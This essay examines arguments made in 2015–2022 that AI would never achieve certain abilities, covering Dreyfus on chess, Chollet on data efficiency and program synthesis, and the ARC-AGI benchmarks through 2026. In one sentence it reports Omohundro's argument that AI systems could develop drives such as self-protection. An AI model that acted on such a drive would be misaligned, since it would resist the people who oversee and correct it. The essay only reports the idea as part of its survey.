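# Arguments for permanent AI limits, 2015–2022: which failed fastest, and why

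## What an argument for a permanent limit claims, and how to test one

An argument for a permanent limit on artificial intelligence (AI) claims that machines, or machines of a particular kind, will never do a certain thing, however much data, money and computing power people give them. Such arguments are about as old as computers. Philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have made them about chess, translation, proof and poetry, and they made many more between 2015 and 2022. In those years deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on examples, moved from laboratories into ordinary products, and critics could see both how impressive it was and how strangely it failed. Machines passed some of the announced limits within a few years, but for others nobody has run a test that could settle the matter.

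What the author of such an argument puts out of reach is a level of performance, a *capability ceiling*, and the reasoning that gets there is a *ceiling argument*. Nearly all ceiling arguments share a skeleton:

1. Task T needs property P.
2. Machines of kind M cannot have P.
3. So machines of kind M will never do T.

P, the *required property*, might be consciousness, a body, or a supply of human-written labels. M might be every possible machine, or only those that learn from text.

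The form is valid, so anyone who accepts the two premises has to accept the conclusion. If a machine of kind M does T, at least one premise was false, but the success doesn't show which. Suppose a critic holds that translating a novel well takes understanding and that computers have none, and a computer then translates a novel well. One reader will conclude that translation never needed understanding, and another that the computer understands. The translation supports both conclusions equally. The critic can go on believing that computers understand nothing, but only by accepting that translating a novel well doesn't take understanding.

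A critic can also reply that the machine was not of kind M, or that what it did was not really T. These replies are sometimes correct, but a critic could make the same replies to defend a refuted theory, so judging them depends heavily on what the critic originally wrote.

Of the two premises, the claim that the task needs the property usually has less support. Most often it rests on an observation about how people do the task, or how it feels to do it. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) objected that our impression of how our own minds work is no evidence of how a machine must work to get the same result, and is not even much evidence of how our brains work. The claim that machines cannot have the property tends to rest on a *descriptive premise*, an account of how AI works at the time of writing. That account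 may be accurate and stay accurate. For example, a system that learned only from text has never seen a tree, and this remains true even if it writes a good essay about trees.

### How much ground a "never" covers

A *universal claim* covers every possible machine, or at least every possible computer. For example, the literary scholar Angus Fletcher argued in 2021 that computers will never be able to write literature. A *method-bound claim* covers a single technique. In 2017, the engineer François Chollet wrote that nobody could train a deep learning model to turn product descriptions into working software, even with millions of examples.

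Readers often mistake a claim that something will not happen soon for a claim that it never will. In an essay on why people get AI predictions wrong, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) wrote that human-like general AI is possible in principle but much further off than many pundits say. He also reported that no program of the day could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Anyone who cites that as a failed "never" misrepresents him, because he was describing the programs of 2017.

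The scope of a claim determines what would refute it. A claim that no computer can do a task is refuted once any computer does it. A claim about a particular method is refuted only when a system succeeds using that method, which is hard to judge because modern systems mix methods. For example, if a language model writes a small program to do a sum, runs it and reports the answer, it is unclear whether deep learning did the sum. A careful critic would have specified whether such cases count, but most didn't. A claim that something won't happen soon can be tested only if it includes a date.

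The arguments for permanent AI limits made in 2015–2022 fall into a few groups. Some critics argued that neural networks need far more examples than people do, and so will never manage tasks where examples are few. Others held that AI will always depend on people to label its data. A large group made arguments about meaning, claiming either that a system that learns only from text cannot understand anything or that machines cannot tell stories. The remaining arguments are based on consciousness or on theorems of mathematics and logic.

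### The test, in order

1. Collect claims that somebody published between 2015 and 2022 and that contain a "never", a "cannot in principle" or something equally strong. "Not for decades" doesn't qualify.
2. Copy the exact wording, with its scope and its hedges. Keep the author's later explanations apart from it.
3. Decide what would refute the claim as worded, and do this before looking at what AI systems went on to do. If nothing could refute it, write that down.
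4. Find two dates. The *first demonstration* is when a system first did the supposedly impossible thing, even unreliably. *Routine performance* starts when generally available systems do it dependably. The *time to failure* runs from publication to one of these, and the answer is meaningless unless it comes with the choice.
5. Grade the claim.

Each claim gets one of four grades. A claim has *failed* if a machine within its scope has done what the author ruled out. It has *failed in part* if machines have done only some of that, or if one of several separate claims in the same argument has failed. It is *standing* if people have seriously tried to refute it and machines still fall short. It is *untested* if nobody has run a test that could refute it, including when no observation ever could. An untested claim hasn't been shown to be right or wrong. It doesn't count as failed just because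 the same people made other claims that failed, or as standing just because nobody has refuted it.

Even someone who follows the steps can go wrong, most easily when collecting claims. Bad predictions are famous because they were bad, and nobody keeps a matching record of the dull ones that held, so a collection of famous failures can't show how often a "never" fails. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) begins its discussion of prediction types with a Boeing engineer's remark that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. But it also points out that the law of conservation of energy is a "never", covering every perpetual motion machine that anyone will ever propose, and that law has held. Choosing claims by date and wording helps somewhat but doesn't remove the bias, because people mostly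 check the claims of well-known authors.

Critics can also be misquoted. They hedge their claims, but others drop the hedges when repeating them, until a critic who doubted one technique in one year is remembered as claiming a permanent limit on what computers can do. Armstrong and colleagues cite Schopenhauer's advice to dishonest debaters, which is to interpret the opponent's thesis as broadly as possible and keep their own narrow.

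The last hazard is choosing the test after seeing the result. Critics do this when they make the test harder after a machine has passed it, and enthusiasts do it when they search a system's outputs for one good example and declare the limit broken.

### Taking a claim apart

Many arguments about AI contain no plain prediction, so readers have to extract one. Armstrong and colleagues spend much of their paper on how to do this fairly. They count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible as well as forecasts with dates. They look for the most reasonable falsifiable version of what the author wrote, and separately for assumptions the author left unstated.

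Such tests often show that an argument rules out less than it first appears to. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a formal system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, a statement that in effect asserts its own unprovability, whereas a person can see that the statement is true. Armstrong and colleagues noticed that this puts no limit on what a machine can do. The most they could conclude from it was that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They also found a hidden assumption, that a real program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner who instantly knows every consequence of its axioms than like a fallible human. Bruce Edmonds had shown that no intelligence can beat all others in every conceivable circumstance, but this still allows a program to outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

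Their hardest case was John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment of 1980. Searle pictured himself locked in a room, following written instructions for handling Chinese symbols so well that his replies look like a native speaker's, while he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He was also explicit that this sets no ceiling on performance, since the room answers perfectly. So Armstrong and colleagues went to the intuitions around the argument and drew three predictions from them:

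- Philosophical progress on the gap between handling symbols and grasping meanings may help people design better AI.
- The symbolic AI of Searle's day, which ran on hand-written rules and logic, will not succeed.
- A project that builds with brain-like components is likelier to succeed than one that copies only what the mind does.

In 2014 they scored the first two as correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI, and said it was too early to judge the third. Their score for the first seems generous. Engineers did abandon hand-written rules, but that doesn't show that philosophy helped them do better. The third now looks weak if "components" means hardware, because systems that hold fluent conversations run on ordinary digital chips. A defender could answer that neural networks are brain-like in the way that matters, and the prediction is worded too loosely to settle whether that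 is right.

The other case studies are more about fairness than extraction. In 1955 four of the best-qualified people alive, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer of work at Dartmouth College and expected significant progress on getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Armstrong and colleagues write that, given what was known at the time, this was about the most trustworthy forecast available, and it was wildly wrong. Hindsight makes it hard to accept that the forecast was trustworthy, which is why they recommend practising on old predictions. They also examine Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems would develop drives such as self-protection. They conclude that he gave good support for the claim that a system *could* develop such drives, but needed further assumptions to show that it very likely *would*.

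The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded them in random order, allowing two extra years for each to come true. Of 531 assessments, 27% rated a statement true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, while the other 11% could not classify it. Reviews commissioned by Kurzweil had credited him with 102 out of 108 predictions on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. The gap is a good reason never to have predictions graded by the people who made them or by their admirers, and the 11% is a reason to include a category for claims that graders can't classify.

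### Dreyfus and the chess computer

The best-known claim that AI would never do something concerns chess, and people dispute whether Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher credited with it, actually made it. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, working on the philosophical questions that thinking machines raise. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), his report the following year, compared AI researchers to alchemists who had got quicksilver out of dirt and then spent centuries trying to get gold out of lead.

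Dreyfus's argument about chess starts with the number of possible moves. Papert put the average at about 30 legal moves per position, against 7 in checkers, so looking six moves ahead means 30⁶ sequences, or 729 million, compared with 7⁶, about 118,000, in checkers. A chess program therefore has to ignore most moves, and it needs rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, to decide which. Yet human players consider fewer than a hundred positions before moving, by an estimate Dreyfus took from Simon's own group. Dreyfus found a clue to how they know where to look in a transcript of a player thinking aloud, who notices that a rook is undefended and only then begins to calculate. He called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculating "counting out". He held that zeroing in depends on "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of the whole board that a player never spells out.

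Dreyfus thought rules could not replace this, because the terms in the rules depend on each other. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced mate is coming, and those in turn depend on which pieces are in danger. A person defines "danger" only as precisely as the situation requires, an ability Dreyfus called ambiguity tolerance. He argued that a digital computer must either cut the definition short and play crudely, or follow the definitions in a circle and be unable to play at all.

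So T is good chess, P is fringe consciousness together with ambiguity tolerance, and M is the digital computer. When Dreyfus wrote "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," he was describing the programs of 1965. But he also listed chess among the "uncomputable games", in a class of activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and said that significant developments in that class "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Papert quotes a later article in which Dreyfus says he is not arguing that no computer could be intelligent, since the brain is an information-processing device and is intelligent. His claim covered only digital computers, but because the whole field ran on them, it was in practice nearly as broad as a universal claim.

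Dreyfus never said what would count as a "significant" development and so refute him, and Papert pressed him on this. If a program that played creditable tournament chess did not count, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and he had no grounds for accusing researchers of self-delusion. If it did count, he was wrong about chess, and nobody could tell where else his method had misled him. Two possible thresholds appear in the texts of the time. Dreyfus wrote of amateur play, and Simon of the world championship.

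A program met the amateur threshold in under two years. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. The result meets the wording of the threshold, but it is a weak first demonstration because it was a single game and Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). The championship threshold took thirty-one years from publication to first demonstration. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5. The machine evaluated 200 million positions a second, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own account. Performance at that level became routine around 2006, when Deep Fritz, a commercial program on PC hardware, beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik.

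The usual explanation for the failure of the chess claim is that a computer could play well by counting out enough moves, without zeroing in. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, think this is only part of the explanation. They reconstruct Dreyfus's reasoning as an elimination of three alternatives. A computer could not follow every line to the end, because Shannon put the number of possible games at 10¹²⁰ or more. It could not use a mathematical shortcut, like the one that solves the matchstick game nim without search, because nobody has one for chess. And it could not prune well enough with heuristics, because Dreyfus believed experts could never put their know-how into rules. Deep Blue did search and prune, but it also held 700,000 grandmaster games. When it recognised a position, it gave extra weight to moves that strong players had chosen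 there, and sometimes it played such a move without searching. It therefore used experts' know-how without anyone having to explain it, a route missing from Dreyfus's list. Deep Blue's success did not disprove his description of human players, who do not examine 200 million positions a second as it did.

By then the dispute had shifted from chess to what Dreyfus had written about it. In 1966 the *New Yorker* summarized his view as being that computers "can't, and won't" win the championship, but didn't make clear whether this meant ever or only by Simon's deadline. By 1997 *Newsweek* was reporting that he had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams traced that story to a sentence in the 1965 report about one game in October 1960, in which a ten-year-old novice beat an unfinished program.

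The day after Kasparov's defeat, Dreyfus debated the philosopher Daniel Dennett on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer. Dennett said it was time for the skeptics to start moving the goalposts, and that Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could play chess. "I never said that computers couldn't play chess," Dreyfus answered. He said he had held from the beginning that chess is a formal game and that computers could in principle play it at world-champion level. Dennett asked him to name, in advance, a few tasks that would always be beyond a robot then under construction at MIT.

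Neither Dreyfus nor Dennett had the record quite right. Martin and Williams find that Dreyfus did allow in 1965 that a digital computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, which includes chess. He never wrote the sentence Dennett attributed to him. But "in principle" there means with unlimited time to try everything, and no chess computer has won that way. He had also written that, past a certain point of refinement, the limits of heuristic programs would become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". The program that beat Kasparov was of this kind, combining search with an evaluation of positions. Armstrong and colleagues reject Dreyfus's later explanations of what he meant because, they argue, the 1965 text strongly suggests a bound on progress, and on chess theirs is the better reading.

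They judge the rest of his argument kindly. He was an outsider with no standing in the field, yet he foresaw, for roughly the right reasons, that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that ambiguity in language would give computers great trouble. He went wrong when he claimed that this trouble set a permanent limit. Simon's forecast was also wrong, by thirty years, but far fewer people mention it.

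### How AI systems learn, and what they can do in December 2026

Dreyfus later narrowed his claim. In a new introduction to his best-known book, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he called the attempt to build general intelligence out of facts and rules a failure, but added, "This failure does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible." He said nobody had proved it impossible. He viewed neural networks more favorably, because their designers supply no rules, only examples of inputs paired with the right outputs.

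A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs improve. Critics in 2015–2022 mostly argued about where the measure of improvement comes from.

The *labelled data* Dreyfus had in mind are pairs, such as a photograph and the word "cat". Typically, a person employed to label the photographs adds the word. The network guesses the label, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the guess closer to the correct one.

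*Self-supervised pretraining* doesn't need a person to label the data. The procedure hides part of some raw data and has the model predict it. For text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Any written text can therefore be used for training.

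*In-context learning* happens after training. A user puts instructions or a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model applies them to a new case while its weights stay the same.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that was well rewarded. Sometimes a program can compute the reward by checking whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests.

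*Reinforcement learning from human ratings* is for qualities that no program can judge, such as how helpful an answer is. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the predicted preference becomes the reward.

As of December 2026, systems trained with some mixture of these methods hold conversations, write in most styles on request, and work as agents, carrying out many steps on a computer towards a goal, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. In mathematics, AI has settled problems that had been open for generations. More than a billion people use these systems. Developers still have only imperfect ways of making sure that the systems do what people intend.

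## Arguments that neural networks need too much data

All of these training methods use far more examples than a person ever gets. Critics between 2015 and 2022 drew three different conclusions from that, and people still confuse them. The mildest was that a network needs many more examples than a person to learn the same thing. A much stronger one was that for some tasks, including programming, no number of examples would be enough. The third was that AI companies would run out of text to train on.

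Only the claim about programming is explicitly about a permanent limit. The comparison with people would imply one if we added the premise that machines can never learn from fewer examples, and the forecast would imply one if nothing could replace the missing text.

### Chollet's essay of 2017

François Chollet, who made the claim about programming, wrote Keras, a software library for building neural networks. The argument in his May 2017 post on the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning*, begins with what a network does to its input.

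A network handles every input, whether text or an image, as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. Each layer moves the points a little, and together the layers carry them from an input, such as a photograph, to an output, such as the word "cat". Chollet compared this to a person smoothing out a crumpled ball of paper with many small movements. The movements must be smooth, with no tears or jumps, because training needs the function to have a slope to determine which way to adjust each weight.

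Chollet saw two problems with this. First, a smooth curve through a set of data points predicts well between neighbouring points but poorly far from them, so the network needs a *dense sampling* of the situations it will be used in. Second, many useful programs are not smooth. A sorting program, for example, repeatedly makes yes-or-no decisions about which of two numbers is bigger. He wrote that for most tasks, either no network of practical size can do them or training may not find one that can.

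He called what networks do *local generalization*, because they handle new inputs only if these closely resemble the old ones. People are capable of *extreme generalization*, which means they can adapt to unfamiliar situations with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few. A network steering a human body through a city would have to die many thousands of times before it learned to avoid cars, and would have to relearn most of that in the next city.

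Chollet predicted that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the right codebase. He said this would hold even with hundreds of thousands or millions of descriptions written by product managers, each paired with the source code that a team of engineers wrote to match. He also said that deep learning models could not do anything that requires reasoning, including programming, the scientific method and long-term planning, "no matter how much data you throw at them". He thought bigger networks would help only superficially.

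The ceiling argument is that deep learning models will never write software from a description, because that takes extreme generalization and they generalize only locally. The claim covers only deep learning. Chollet also wrote of "current" deep learning techniques, though his phrase about data somewhat weakens this hedge. In a companion post, *The future of deep learning*, he expected better systems that would combine networks with program-like parts such as loops, memory and search, and would learn these parts instead of getting them from engineers. Such a system might even count as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

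Chollet also said in the companion post that the limits apply to self-supervised and reinforcement learning as much as to learning from human labels, because it is not fundamentally important where the labels come from. Pointing out that today's models learn without labelled pairs therefore doesn't save the prediction.

### Two critics who did not say "never"

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known numbers comparing how much data neural networks and people need. One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes. DQN, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the game by trial and error over about 924 hours of play, almost 500 times the two hours of practice that a professional player got, but still scored less than a tenth as well. An improved version scored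 below 3.5% of the professional's score after two hours of play and eventually reached 83%.

Lake and colleagues explained this by what people already know. A new player comes to a game knowing about objects, falling, enemies and goals, and they called this knowledge "start-up software". They wanted AI researchers to give machines something similar, and they were happy for neural networks to be part of it. They did not claim that networks could never learn quickly.

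Gary Marcus, a psychologist, was probably the most persistent critic of deep learning. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten concerns. The first is data hunger, and the others include weak transfer to new situations, opacity, and trouble telling causes from correlations. The headings in the list tend to include the words "thus far", which limits the claims to deep learning as it stood at the time. Marcus illustrated data hunger with an invented word. People who are told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 know at once whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning currently had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition in words.

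Marcus came closest to claiming a permanent limit when he wrote that deep learning must be supplemented by other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). The claim is untested as worded, and it is hard to grade because people don't agree on what counts as a supplement or as AGI.

### Learning from a handful of examples

Marcus's missing mechanism turned up about two years later. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3, a network from OpenAI with 175 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next fragment of text, on about 300 billion fragments. The team then tested its in-context learning, with prompts along these lines:

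```
hot → cold
tall → short
early →
```

The model deals with it in four steps:

1. The software cuts the prompt into word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. Layer by layer, the network updates each fragment's list, using the fragments that came before it. By the last layer, the list at the final arrow reflects the pattern in the lines above, where each arrow leads from a word to its opposite.
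3. From that list the network computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and "late" comes out high.
4. The software picks "late" and prints it.

Without the two finished lines, the network would have little reason to prefer "late" to, say, "morning".

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones, but less than 10% of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17, so it had not simply memorized the answers. They also gave it definitions of made-up words and asked for a sentence using each. GPT-3 sensibly used "farduddle", defined as to jump up and down really fast.

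Chollet doesn't accept that this is learning. In the latest edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he compares a language model to a database of millions of small text-processing programs that it picked up in training. On this view, the examples in the prompt only help the model find the right program. The model's trouble with five-digit sums fits his account, since a model that had learned the method for adding would manage them. But if a user has only three examples and the model can still do the task, a shortage of examples for that task was not a permanent barrier, whether the model learned the task or looked it up.

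Brown and colleagues conceded, however, that GPT-3 was pretrained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. In effect, pretraining had supplied the start-up software that Lake and colleagues asked for, but it took an enormous amount of data.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a network that starts from nothing and gets two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, about as much as the professional in the Frostbite comparison. EfficientZero learns a model that predicts what each move will lead to, then searches ahead inside that model, so it can practise without playing. Its average score was nearly twice the human average, and its median score was a little above human level, which is roughly what DQN had achieved with 500 times the data. The general gap of several hundredfold had closed within five years, but on Frostbite,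 the game that made the gap famous, EfficientZero scored well under a tenth of the human score.

### From a product description to software

Chollet's prediction about software took longer to fail, and the date depends on how large a program has to be before it counts as a codebase. The first serious evidence came from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They made Codex by training a GPT model further on public Python code. Their test, HumanEval, has 164 problems that each describe in words what a short function should do, and a program checks the model's code by running it against tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none. With 100 tries per problem, Codex wrote at least one correct solution for 70.2% of them.

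A short function is much less than a codebase. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) reported a closer result in March 2023, a little under six years after Chollet's essay. Given a list of features for a three-dimensional game, with a player, an enemy, a defender and moving obstacles, an early version of GPT-4 wrote a working game in one attempt. This is a reasonable first demonstration, because GPT-4 was a deep network working without tools and the prompt was much like a small product description. It is also a generous choice, because the game was below the standard of a team of engineers.

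After that, models began to complete longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of tasks the best models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was a few minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Agents now often finish day-long jobs, so it is hard to deny that performance has become routine. That puts the argument's time to failure at about nine years.

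Chollet's prediction has failed as worded. His defenders have one good reply, which is that a coding agent does more than map a description to code with a network. It also searches files, runs programs, reads the error messages and tries again, which looks a lot like the mixture of networks and program-like parts that he recommended in 2017. But the engineers in his own example use the same compilers and test programs, and the part of the agent that determines what to write is a deep network trained in ways that his companion post had covered.

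His idea of what the task needs may still explain where agents do best. When an agent can run tests on its code, it gets an exact signal about whether it has succeeded. Nobody has such a test for whether a codebase is the "appropriate" one for a product manager's vague description, so agents should do worse there.

### Chollet's puzzles

Software is not a clean test of extreme generalization, because the internet is full of code that models can train on. In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles intended to be impossible to practise for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and one unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or schooling. Chollet designed the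 puzzles to measure what he had said deep learning lacked, but he never said that machines would always fail.

For five years, results on François Chollet's ARC puzzles supported his argument. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, they grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but their scores without a reasoning step rose only from 0% to around 10%.

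That changed in December 2024 with o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to produce long chains of reasoning before answering. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet reported that o3 had scored 75.7% within the $10,000 computing limit of the puzzles' public leaderboard, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were not public. Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

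In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had set up to run the contests, released harder puzzles in the same format, ARC-AGI-2. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, up from about 30, and o3's score at a reasonable cost fell to the low double digits. The best contest entry that year scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so they lag behind systems with larger budgets. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at under $8 each, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

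A year later the contest entries had caught up. The 2026 results came out on 4 December, and Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams had passed the grand-prize threshold of 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems, which uses an open-source language model shrunk to fit the contest's hardware. Several agents separately write programs that turn the first grid into the second and test them on the examples, then another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answer. In 2017, Chollet wrote that he expected program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits some examples, to take off. It has, and in systems like this one a neural network now guides the search.

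Small networks also needed less data than the dense-sampling argument suggests. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than many large language models, though only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the argument over test conditions

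In March 2026 the foundation replaced puzzles with games. In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines the score by how many actions the player needs. Suppose a typical human tester needed *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needed *a*. Its score for the level is then

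S = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

(The paper's formula caps *h*/*a* before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) So an AI that needs 100 actions where a person needed 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many as a person scores 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so skill on the early levels doesn't make up for failing the late ones. The total score is the average over all games. To save money, the foundation stops the AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

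In March the best models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, while the foundation said that humans could solve 100% of the games. The gap was smaller than these figures suggest, because the foundation kept a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, and the scoring counts actions as well as wins. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

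OpenAI's larger complaint was about the *harness*, the software around the model. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record once it passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model at the time, therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move. In July OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarizes old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

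Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he told critics that a harness is off limits if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, but that general settings available to any customer are fair. There is a solid reason to restrict custom harnesses, since their gains may not carry over to other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues got about 99% by having unchanged models write each game's rules as a program (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). But they used the public games, which are easier and never count toward the foundation's official scores.

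Then in September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games, which it keeps off the internet, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own settings, for about $19,000. In a run with OpenAI's settings, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

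With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7% on the same games, an eightfold rise within months. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that those two scores came from different harnesses. The title overstates the harness's role, because the harness settings don't contain any knowledge of the games.

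Astra also scored 96.7% with OpenAI's settings when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which suggests that much of the gain came from remembering the game rather than thinking longer about each move. The human testers could remember what they had just done, so OpenAI's settings seem closer to the conditions people played under. The foundation also has good reason to test whether a model can manage with only the notes it chooses to keep, and it now publishes both scores. In December, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with OpenAI's settings and 70.3% without them, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%.

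### How Chollet reads the results

Chollet has changed his mind about the systems but not about his theory. *Deep Learning with Python* still describes a network as a smooth curve fitted to data, and says that larger models have made no progress on the problems he raised in 2017. In his view, models such as o3 no longer just apply the curve, because they search or reason during the test, which he calls *test-time adaptation*. He credits o3 with signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", but he also complained that o3 was inefficient, since its best score cost over $20,000 a puzzle.

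Chollet's 2017 claim still holds for novel puzzles if it covers only networks that answer without a reasoning stage. Ordinary language models stayed near 10% on ARC-AGI-1 through a huge increase in size, and *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet among its developers, reports that models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. His companion post also named certain reinforcement learning methods among the ways to train systems that go beyond smooth functions, and companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning.

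But he had also written that the limits apply to reinforcement learning, and the reasoning models are still the kind of network he was criticizing. They produce their chains of reasoning one fragment at a time by applying the same smooth function repeatedly. His mistake was probably the premise that a smooth function can't carry out step-by-step logic well enough to be useful. In the textbook he half concedes that it can, saying that one could to an extent embed discrete programs in a smooth function, much as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. He adds that this is a poor way to do it, which may be true, but it works.

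Chollet and his colleagues have another explanation for some of the scores. They believe that AI companies trained their models, on purpose or by accident, on enormous numbers of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times. This would give it the dense sampling that Chollet said in 2017 a network needs. As evidence they cite Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt neither named ARC nor explained which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not that it relied on it.

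The same explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. An outsider can't rule out that OpenAI trained on many invented games. But if it did, the dense-sampling defence becomes almost impossible to refute, because whatever a network learns to do, someone can say that its training must have covered similar tasks.

Chollet and his colleagues now put the limit elsewhere, arguing in the ARC-AGI-3 paper that reasoning models can automate any field if the model knows enough about it and something can check its answers exactly. They say human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way, which seems too strong, since most people reason badly about fields they know nothing about. They also wrote in April that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach. They plan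 to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. They do not claim that these limits are permanent, and the foundation has said all along that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI.

### Running out of text

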